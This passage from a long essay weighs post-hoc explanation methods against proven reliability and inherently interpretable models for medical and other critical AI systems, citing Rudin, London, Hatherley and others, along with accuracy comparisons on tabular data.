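Removing A would lower the estimate from 80% to 20%, but a doctor who sees that A has a credit of 40 might expect it to fall only to 40%. Of the 70 points, 40 arise only when A and B occur together, and SHAP splits these equally between the two. The credits are correct by SHAP's definition, but they don't show that the factors interact.

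Real models raise two further difficulties. The 46 facts in Caruana's pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations, so the software has to estimate the credits from a sample. Most models also can't run with a fact missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. If it treats the facts as independent, it may combine one patient's upper blood pressure reading of 85 with another's lower reading of 100, which is physically impossible. The credits then depend partly on how the model treats patients who could not exist. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, report a recommendation to keep such cases out of the calculation.

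### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of which pixels an image model is sensitive to. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a version that calculates how much the score for a category, such as "dog", would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, and the map displays its size, ignoring the sign, as brightness. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, which is much faster than running the network on thousands of altered copies of the image. But the method requires access to the network's parameters, so an outsider couldn't use it on a model whose parameters are secret.

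These maps do contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them, with some further image processing, to draw boxes around the objects in photographs. The network had been trained only on the names of the objects, not their positions, yet in about 54% of the test images at least one of five attempts was correct.

Sensitivity to small changes is different from importance, though. Suppose a shadow on a lung is so dense that making it slightly lighter would not affect the score. The map would not highlight the shadow, even if the network would have given a low score without it. The map also leaves out the sign of each effect, so it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Other heat-map methods avoid some of these problems.

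Cinà and colleagues identify a general problem with heat maps. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the network is responding to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Explanations of models that use health records are easier to interpret, because a value such as glucose level has a clear meaning and a doctor can judge whether it should matter. This distinction is sensible, but it complicates the defence of post-hoc explanation, because readable models have also done well on records, as Caruana's pneumonia model shows. The explanations are therefore clearest where a hospital may least need a black box.

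### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed the model's result. For example, a defendant might learn that he would have been rated low risk with one prior arrest instead of three. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) presents such explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

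To find one, the software searches for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but produces the desired output. One common method is to minimise

distance(x, x′) + λ × (f(x′) − desired output)²

and to raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. In the two-factor example, suppose the hospital admits anyone with a risk above 25%. Without A, the patient's risk would be 20% and she would go home. Without B, it would be 30% and she would stay. The explanation is therefore that she would have gone home if she had not had A. If the threshold were 35%, removing either factor would be enough, and someone would have to decide which one the software reports.

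Counterfactuals partly answer Rudin's argument that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her argument applies to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A counterfactual is a single claim about the model's output, and anyone who can run the model can check it. It can be exactly true but covers very little, so the patient in the example learns nothing about what B does. The change it describes may also be impossible, such as being ten years younger, and knowing about it helps her only if the hospital has recorded her age wrongly.

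### Useful without being faithful

Hatherley and colleagues describe three main ways in which doctors can benefit from an explanation that only approximates the model.

Explanations may help doctors predict what a model will do. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. They argue that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the model and a better idea of how much weight to give it. In a DARPA study that Turek describes, software explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar images, and the radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting the condition itself. But the benefit must depend on the method, since a SHAP credit of 40 for factor A would lead many people to the wrong prediction.

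Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can make doctors and models more accurate when they work together. They cite an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with heat maps than with the model's output alone, but they accept that researchers still need to find out when explanations have this effect.

Their third claim is that an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision. They would combine it with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call "institutional explanations", which cover how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its future users. The doctor would also have information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. Together, these would give a patient better reasons to accept the Seoul network's estimate of 42% than a red patch on a lung alone would. But most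 of the added justification comes from the information about the system, which the hospital could provide without a heat map.

Critics would reply that an explanation that doesn't match the model's computation is only a rationalisation. Hatherley and colleagues answer with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, when the real reason is that it would change the manager's own job. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject it. But they admit that such reasons are a poor guide to action, since finding the money would not change the manager's mind. The same could happen in a hospital. If a heat map highlights diseased lung but the network is responding to a mark left by the x-ray machine, the network's estimate may stay high after the lung has healed.

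### Experts and ideal gases

Human experts don't always reach their judgements the way they say they do. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and only then describe its ragged edge. Hatherley and colleagues note that we confidently rely on such explanations, although they too can be biased or encourage overconfidence. They ask why post-hoc explanations of AI models should have to meet a higher standard.

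The comparison with a radiologist is a good reply to anyone who insists on perfect faithfulness. But a colleague can question the radiologist further, or show her another scan and see whether she sticks to her reasons. Patients also trust her largely because of her training and record, and would probably still trust her if she explained herself badly. The comparison therefore supports asking for proof of reliability at least as much as it supports asking for explanations.

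Hatherley and colleagues also borrow an argument from the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019). Scientists learn a great deal from models that are literally false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas, but it predicts the pressure in a tyre very well. Páez argues that the tools used to make black boxes understandable likewise "need not be truthful representations of the models".

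Chemists, however, know when the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressure or when a gas is close to turning liquid, while a doctor looking at a heat map usually doesn't know when the map is unreliable. Páez's argument works best for explanations that come with a measure of their own error, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can lead doctors to follow a model when it is wrong. They suggest making doctors record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before seeing the model's recommendation, and showing them several explanations instead of one. These precautions take time, which a doctor with a heavy caseload may not have.

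### Several problems, with no single cure

Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, the idea that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. Someone may want to know how a model works as a whole, why it produced one output, or how a particular feature affects it. Developers may want a readable model that performs as well as the opaque one. LIME addresses only the question about one output. The ethical problems are separate, and some can be remedied without explanation. For instance, good figures on a model's reliability can help a doctor decide whether to accept its advice. Hatherley and colleagues also call for careful training of doctors, gradual and reversible introduction of new systems, and monitoring of those systems in use.

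If they are right, heat maps can be useful without revealing every bias, just as a thermometer is useful without measuring blood pressure. But a useful explanation doesn't necessarily make a black box safe enough for critical decisions, or better than a readable model. Someone could accept their whole argument and still support Rudin's ban on black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Cinà and colleagues, who also defend post-hoc methods, recommend a simple readable model "whenever possible".

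### Systems with no user to inform

The benefits that Hatherley and colleagues describe mostly depend on a doctor reading the explanation before deciding what to do. Some critical systems have nobody in that position. A neural network that controlled a protective relay or flew a collision-avoidance manoeuvre would act before anyone could read an explanation.

DARPA's programme included autonomous vehicles but still assumed a human user. In Gunning and Aha's account, an operator gives the vehicle a mission, reviews an explanation of its behaviour afterwards, and decides which tasks to give it next. If a vehicle took a long detour because it had mistaken a dry riverbed for water, the operator could keep it away from riverbeds until engineers corrected the fault. This would make later missions safer, but the explanation would come too late to protect anyone harmed by the detour.

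Developers can use explanations before a system goes into service. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before an expensive clinical trial, and the same should hold for a relay or an autopilot. Speed hardly matters at this stage, so a method like LIME, which took about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network in 2016, is acceptable in a laboratory even though it would be useless in an emergency. Since nobody can read an explanation for every case, Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, also devised a method that picks a small set of cases which together cover the most important features. It can choose only from the cases it is given, so it may miss how the system would behave in a kind of fault that has never occurred.

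An accident investigator needs more than a useful approximation, because a plausible but wrong explanation could lead engineers to repair the wrong part. Counterfactuals are the most promising method. As with the sepsis alarm, an investigator who has the recorded inputs and the same version of the model can change one reading and see whether the model still turns the aircraft. That would show exactly how the output depends on that reading, though not why the network learned to depend on it.

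For systems that act alone, post-hoc explanation is a tool for developers and investigators. It does not let anyone stop a bad decision as it happens, so letting such a system act has to be justified by a model that engineers can read or by evidence that the system works.

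## The case for requiring proven reliability instead of explanation

Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century because trials show that it helps, although nobody is sure how it works. People who put reliability first want hospitals to judge AI models the same way. They warn that if hospitals also insist on an explanation, they may end up with a less accurate model or neglect the testing.

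The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and described him as a figurehead for those who value accuracy above explanation. They found no consensus in the literature and no sign that opinion was moving either way.

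### Lithium, mastectomies and bridges

London accepts that some experts can explain what they do. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, because engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate them. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors used aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They also adjust treatments to a patient's age or other illnesses without always being able to say what guided them.

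Explanations can do harm if people trust them too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this plausible theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

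London fears that a demand for explainable AI would repeat this mistake by leading hospitals to choose a model they can understand over a more accurate one. Missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests harm patients, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that the models' benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

The testing he wants is demanding. Regulators would approve a model only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and look for the conditions in which it fails. They would then compare it with current care in a trial that measured patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

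The bridge example also limits the argument's scope. London's conclusion applies to fields where people know little about causes, but engineers know a great deal about short circuits and how aircraft fly. Demanding an explanation is therefore more reasonable for a system that controls a protective relay than for one that reads x-rays. But some engineering tasks are more like medicine. For example, nobody has a complete theory to predict which century-old cable under New York will fail next.

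### London's answer to the asthma error

London agrees with Caruana that the asthma prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care and wrong as a guide to who needs it, but he draws a different lesson from the error. He argues that people should establish what decisions a dataset can support and use the model only for those. He adds that a model with full information about treatment would have learned how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics who don't receive it.

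This diagnosis is good, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have discovered the problem. A trial of the kind London recommends could have revealed it, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone without the care they needed. Even then, if the model had saved lives on average, the harm to asthmatics would have stayed hidden unless someone checked their outcomes separately. The researchers of the 1990s found the problem by reading one rule, before any patient was at risk.

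Reading a model can show people what to test for and spare patients a harmful test. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They think thorough testing should be the default for every model, and that people should decide separately whether a particular model also needs an explanation.

### Trusting a reliable process

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, but base it on the weaknesses of present explanation methods. They argue that these methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. As Cinà and colleagues describe this view, explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single output is sensible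 and falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation, and caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. Better explanation methods could change their conclusion, but London's argument would still apply.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) base the position on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is there, even if she does not know how her eyes and brain work. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes what this "computational reliabilism" requires of a medical model. Developers must validate it on cases outside the training data and compare its results with those of earlier and competing models, to make sure it has not merely learned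 spurious correlations. They must also consult experts at every stage.

Durán and Jongsma object that using a second opaque program to explain the first doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor must then trust the second program. This is a fair objection to heat maps and LIME, but it doesn't apply to readable models such as CURB-65, which need no second program to explain them.

Maya Krishnan (2020) questions whether opacity is the real problem. People usually want an interpretable model for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and she argues that they can often pursue that purpose directly. The pulse oximeter, which Theunissen and Browning discuss, is an example. It estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, a well-understood method. Yet its readings are often too high for people with darker skin, which makes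 them look safer than they are. A 2020 study documented this error by comparing the readings with arterial blood measurements. A hospital could check a black box for discrimination in the same way.

However, a comparison reveals only the differences that someone thought to measure. Skin colour is an obvious thing to check, but few people would have thought to test whether a model underrated the risk to patients with a history of chest pain, as the pneumonia model seems to have done.

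### Apparent understanding, and the dialysis exception

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also doubt the benefits of explainable AI, but they separate post-hoc explanations from interpretable models more sharply than London does. They say a post-hoc explanation gives only "ersatz understanding", because it may not be faithful to the model. A doctor who receives one feels better informed and may become overconfident. After an accident, an investigator might have to piece together partial explanations of several black boxes in the same product, which could obscure the cause.

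Babic and colleagues would accept an unexplained black box for most diagnosis and treatment if it is more accurate. One of their examples is a neural network that detects irregular heartbeats. They suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes, which they expect to build more trust than an explanation would.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used predictions of kidney damage to allocate them, they would want an interpretable model from the outset, with rules fixed in advance, even if it were less accurate. They call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". *“Just” accuracy?* similarly argues that fair allocation requires explainability, though it accepts London's account of uncertainty in medicine.

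The exception makes sense because a better heartbeat detector can help every patient, while a dialysis machine given to one patient is unavailable to another, who can reasonably ask why. But with a less accurate model, some machines will go to the wrong patients, and Babic and colleagues don't say how much accuracy a hospital should give up for an explanation. Many decisions are also hard to classify. For example, a pneumonia score predicts who will die, but it also helps determine who gets an intensive-care bed when beds are short.

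### Few models face the tests that drugs do

The comparison with lithium assumes that someone has tested the model as thoroughly as drugs are tested. London reports that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those in the final stage of trials fail. Doctors can accept treatments whose mechanisms are unknown partly because so many plausible ones fail in trials.

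AI products have had an easier route. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most medical AI devices as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial. This is a strong objection to citing lithium in defence of the black boxes that hospitals buy. It doesn't refute London, who wants more testing, and Babic and colleagues also call for more well-designed trials, at least for some of the riskier devices.

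Trial results may also transfer less well for a model than for a drug. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that doctors can often apply a drug's results elsewhere, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the data differ. They reply that transfer depends on good data and honest reporting, and that a model with a sensible explanation can also fail at a new site.

Whether a model helps also depends on the people who use it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter et al., 2022) examines a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers there recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests, and every minute without chest compressions makes survival less likely. On past calls, the system recognised more cases than the dispatchers did and was faster, sometimes by minutes. But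 in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who received none. They rarely acted on the alerts adequately, even though they knew how well the system had performed.

The result supports London's demand for trials, since tests on past calls had suggested that the system would help. It also shows that an accurate model is useless if people ignore it. Amann and colleagues think an explanation might have helped, for instance by highlighting the words that triggered the alert. They also note that the system's many false alarms might have put the dispatchers off even if the alerts had come with good explanations. The trial did not include a version with explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped. Amann and colleagues oppose both a general legal requirement for explainability and a ban on particular kinds of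 algorithm, and would assess each system separately.

### One patient at a time

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that the lithium comparison fails because a trial shows what works for a group, while a doctor has to decide about one person. A doctor doesn't know how lithium works in the brain, but she knows why she is prescribing it. Her patient has unstable moods, and the drug helped a certain share of people in the trials, who were similar to her patient in age and other respects. If a black box recommends a treatment, she may learn its estimated chance of success but not which facts about her patient led to the recommendation.

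Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, as she would with the people in a drug trial. She can then judge whether the model is likely to work for patients like hers, but not whether it has gone wrong this time, perhaps because someone mistyped a blood pressure. A drug trial can't show whether a drug will help a particular patient either. Lithium, for example, does not help everyone, but a doctor can watch how the patient responds and change the prescription. If a model wrongly predicts that a pneumonia patient will survive at home, the doctor may discover the mistake too late.

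Chan also argues that doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and that this requires being able to explain a diagnosis or treatment. Besides its role in consent, an explanation can help a patient accept an upsetting diagnosis or continue a treatment that has unpleasant side effects. A doctor who roughly understands why a treatment suits the patient can also relieve the side effects without making the treatment less effective.

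Chan allows two exceptions. Doctors may use a black box for patients so ill that they have little to lose, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions they can confirm for themselves, as a writer does with a spellchecker. Under the co-pilot rule, the 78-year-old woman's doctor could examine her again because of the Seoul network's high estimate, despite her low CURB-65 score. If he still found no reason for alarm, he could follow his own judgement, or tell her about the disagreement and let her decide.

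This rule discards the model's advice in cases where the model may have detected something the doctor cannot. Whether more patients die as a result depends on whether the doctor or the model is usually right when they disagree. An overall accuracy score doesn't show this, because it includes all the easy cases in which they agree. A hospital could find out by recording the disagreements and what happened to the patients.

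### Is it a double standard?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that people often ask more of algorithms than of one another. A judge explains a sentence by citing the defendant's record and the need to protect the public, and nobody expects her to describe the activity of her neurons. They think algorithmic decisions should be explained in the same everyday terms, and that some proposed rules would demand more. London makes a related point about doctors, whose judgement depends on an opaque network of neurons. Developers can at least readily test and improve software.

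Blackman and Veerapen add examples from ordinary medical practice. Doctors call an illness idiopathic when they don't know its cause, and they make some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. About half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Yet critics of black boxes seldom conclude that patients with idiopathic illnesses cannot consent to treatment.

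These examples show that patients and doctors can manage without knowing causes, but they are weaker evidence that doctors can manage without reasons. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the tests she ordered and the diseases they ruled out, so a colleague who notices that she forgot one can correct her. A colleague reviewing a black box's diagnosis has no such list to check.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should sometimes be more transparent than people. One reason for treating them differently is scale. A radiologist with a bad habit harms her own patients, and colleagues with different habits may catch some of her mistakes. If a thousand hospitals install the same model, they all get the same fault. Cinà and colleagues argue for closer oversight of AI than of ordinary treatments, partly because AI can spread so quickly and may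 rely on spurious correlations. But closer oversight could mean stricter testing, so this argument alone does not show that explanations are needed.

### Keeping a person in charge

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that medical AI doesn't generally need to be explainable, provided a clinician makes the decision and treats the model's output as one piece of evidence among others. They think many advocates of explainability confuse using a black box with letting it decide alone. They object to autonomous black boxes because of European fundamental rights and because patients should be able to understand and appeal decisions about their care.

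One argument for requiring proven reliability instead of explanation is that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can never be better than the best model overall. This is true, but the two may be equally good, and no developer ever finds the best possible model. The argument therefore doesn't show that a hospital would lose any accuracy in practice by choosing an explainable model.

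Their reliance on the clinician is a bigger weakness. They cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell a model's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones, and use it to argue that explanations may not help. If clinicians do struggle with this, they are also a poor safeguard against the errors of an unexplained model. The patient can still ask the clinician for reasons and appeal, but neither will prevent the error.

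London's argument gives less support to a rule against autonomous systems. If trials justify a treatment, they should also be able to justify an autonomous system. His example of suitable testing is a trial of an autonomous system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes.

### Explaining the institution behind the model

Theunissen and Browning take a middle position. They think a doctor deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know whether its makers understood her work, and she can't learn this from a heat map or an accuracy score. Following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, they compare this to surgery. Patients accept the consent form because they already trust the training, licensing and supervision behind it, rather than trusting the surgeon because of what the form says.

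Theunissen and Browning want their institutional explanations, which Hatherley and colleagues would use alongside post-hoc ones, to give doctors similar grounds for trust. For a pneumonia model, such an explanation might answer these questions:

- What does the estimate assume about the patient's treatment?
- Which patients did the developers use to train the model, and for whom is it less reliable?
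- How did doctors and nurses contribute to the design, and how well did the model work on their wards?
- How did the developers weigh missed deaths against false alarms?
- When will someone test it again?

Telling doctors about the role of treatment would have prevented the misunderstanding over asthma. Theunissen and Browning doubt that a list of important features would have helped, since it would only have named asthma as the reason for the low estimate. But the researchers in the 1990s noticed the problem because of a rule that contained much the same information. Developers can't warn doctors about a problem they haven't noticed.

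The question about wards comes from Google's experience with a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit images. In clinics, many photographs were blurred or dark, the system often couldn't read them, and it became a burden to the nurses. An early visit to a clinic would probably have revealed these problems.

Whether it is acceptable to use a model can also change over time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning consider this defensible at first, when hospitals had little else to guide them. But they think that eight months later, after the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, it was no longer acceptable to use the model without an independent test.

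They also describe a friend who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round because a model predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the model, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. The developers could have supplied this information on a single page without explaining how the model calculated its predictions. But her doctors would have had to take the developers' word for it unless someone independent had checked it.

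## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it published a chart that showed deep learning as accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees as less accurate but easier to explain. The announcement claimed that "often the highest performing methods (e.g., deep learning) are the least explainable" (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). Rudin points out that DARPA drew the chart without data and that its axes have no units. Removing parts of an accurate model could produce a similar curve, but nobody would build a good interpretable model that way.

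London's and Rudin's arguments both depend on whether the chart is right. London's charge that a preference for simpler models is lethal applies only where those models are less accurate. Rudin's ban on black boxes would remove very few if interpretable models seldom performed as well. The evidence differs a great deal between kinds of data and also depends on how the developer builds the interpretable model.

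### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. CORELS, a program that Rudin and her collaborators developed, produced this list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
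- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

To find it, CORELS minimised the same kind of total as Rudin's method for points scores, adding a penalty λ for each rule to the share of training cases that the list gets wrong. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules with 34% errors has a total of 0.37 (0.34 + 0.03), and a list of ten rules with 30% errors has a total of 0.40 (0.30 + 0.10). The program would return the short list, despite its extra errors. If λ were 0.005, the totals would be 0.355 and 0.35, and the program would return the long list. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much accuracy on the training data to give up for a shorter list. The loss on new cases may be smaller, because some of the extra rules may only fit chance patterns in the training data.

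Older programs build a list one condition at a time, adding whichever helps most at each step. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do just as well. When such a program does badly, nobody can tell whether short lists are unsuited to the problem or the program missed a good one. CORELS can prove that no other list has a lower total. It uses theorems to discard huge numbers of lists without checking each one, and it finished the Broward County search in less than a minute.

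Rudin reports that on the Broward County data, the three rules were right about as often as COMPAS, which uses some 130 factors, both for people who were later arrested and for people who were not. This counts against COMPAS but doesn't show much about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may not be very accurate. Rudin's better evidence is that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well across many types of crime. That is plausible, since an arrest depends partly on later events, such as whether the person finds work, which no model can determine from a criminal record.

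A longer set of rules can still provide a short explanation for a decision. Rudin imagines a lender that refuses a loan if any of several hundred conditions holds. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. An auditor looking for a bad rule would still have to read every rule.

### Points and curves

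Scoring systems like CURB-65 replace the rules with points. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a larger number of them, one for prior arrests under local ordinances, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It takes away a point for being 40 or over. RiskSLIM, the program that produced it, chose both the facts and the points. The risk is

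1 / (1 + exp(1 − score))

so it rises from 11.9% at a score of −1 to 95.3% at a score of 4. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a risk of 26.9%.

Each point multiplies the predicted odds of arrest by about 2.7 for everyone, so the score can't account for a fact that matters more for some people than for others. A readable score can also be unfair. Rudin mentions one from 1928 that raised a prisoner's predicted risk for being a "recent immigrant", although anyone who looked at the score could see this.

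Additive models, such as the one that exposed the asthma error, replace the points with a curve for each fact and a grid for some pairs of facts. The pairs can matter a lot. In the SHAP example, the patient's risk of dying was 10% with neither factor, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 80% with both. On the log-odds scale, A adds 1.35 and B adds 0.81, so a model without a pair term that got the first three risks right would predict a risk of 49% with both factors. A pair term of about 1.42 corrects this to 80%. If the danger arose only when three factors occurred together, the model would need a term for all three, which nobody could view as a simple graph. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy on data where such higher-order interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly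 small datasets.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how Microsoft's explainable boosting machine, a leading additive model, learns its curves. The program takes one fact at a time, fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, and moves on to the next fact. It cycles through the facts many times, then adds up all the trees for each fact to get that fact's curve. It also searches for useful pairs of facts, and it averages the results over several samples of the data to make them more stable.

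Developers can also learn each curve with a neural network. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) use a separate small network for each fact about a customer and for each pair of facts they include. Nobody can interpret the parameters of these networks, but this doesn't matter much, because a graph can fully show what a network with only one or two inputs does. Laub and colleagues report that their model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons.

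### Readable networks for images

None of this works on raw images. A rule about the brightness of five pixels would be useless, since the same tumour can appear anywhere in a scan. Rudin suggests starting from how experts explain an image to each other, usually by pointing to parts of it and saying what they resemble.

A prototype network imitates this. During training, it picks out parts of the training images that are typical of each category, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble these prototypes, adds up the weighted similarities for each category, and chooses the category with the highest total. A user can look at the matched parts side by side, and unlike a heat map, these matches are steps in the calculation. Rudin says that such networks are harder to train but have been about as accurate as the networks they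 were adapted from.

However, only the last step of the calculation is readable, because an ordinary deep network still determines what counts as similar. It might match two x-rays because the same machine took both, while the doctor assumes the match is based on the shadows on the lungs.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts as their intermediate steps. For example, a network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays first estimates concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, then calculates the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who notices a wrongly detected bone spur can correct the estimate and get a new grade. But experts have to spend time labeling these concepts in the training images.

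The concepts can also leak other information, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.81 in images from one hospital and 0.83 in images from another with sicker patients. To a doctor, both scores mean "probably a bone spur", but the second part of the model can learn to treat them differently, which means it is using the hospital to predict the grade. Developers can reduce the leak by passing on only a yes or no for each concept, but this discards useful information about uncertain cases and can make the model less accurate.

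How much accuracy an image model loses by being readable therefore depends on how strictly one defines "readable". Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce accuracy is about networks whose last step is readable. A model restricted to a short list of rules about pixels would lose most of the accuracy that deep learning has gained.

Text poses a similar problem. The simplest readable model for clinical notes adds up a weight for each word. It can't distinguish "pneumonia, no sign of cancer" from "cancer, no sign of pneumonia", because the two notes contain the same words. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, arguing that readable models need not be less accurate on tables but treating images and natural language separately.

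### What the comparisons found

Most of the good comparisons use tabular data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested four kinds of black box and an additive model without pairwise interaction terms. Eight of its real datasets had a yes-or-no outcome, on subjects including breast cancer, diabetes, spam and wine quality. On these, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 and the additive model had 0.900.

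Out of 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would put about 83 in the wrong order, and the additive model 100. The difference is small for a spam filter, but it could matter in a hospital.

Liyanage and Thayasivam quote figures for the explainable boosting machine from its own software documentation. Those figures compare it with XGBoost, a black-box model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees and is a standard choice for tabular data.

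| Data | Linear or logistic model | Additive model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets (Selbæk and Hammer) | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| Income (Liyanage and Thayasivam) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease (Liyanage and Thayasivam) | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| Card fraud (Liyanage and Thayasivam) | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The additive model beat XGBoost on heart disease, but so did even logistic regression. The dataset is small, and flexible models tend to fit the noise in small datasets. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the additive model themselves, it scored an AUC of 0.887 on 230 heart disease test patients.

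Results for newer designs are similar. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network built to be interpretable matched XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly worse on three others. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes, and an additive model she had helped build won a prize. But most of these results come from people with a stake in interpretable models, who may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals.

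Rudin makes the same complaint about the other side. Journals often reject papers that find little difference between methods, so researchers have a reason to leave out accurate simple models or tune them badly. On tabular data, she adds, changing one algorithm's settings can affect its accuracy more than switching algorithms.

Black-box models have also improved. TabPFN is a large neural network pretrained on many tables, so it can make predictions from a new table without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN over 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the latest version, TabPFN-3, had a higher AUC than another leading tree method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. An additive model that matches XGBoost might still be less accurate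 than the best black box.

The advantage doesn't extend to all medical data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease, but worse on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). Both models are black boxes, so these comparisons don't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. They do show that the best black box for a regulator to use as a yardstick depends on the data.

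### What an explanation of a black box leaves out

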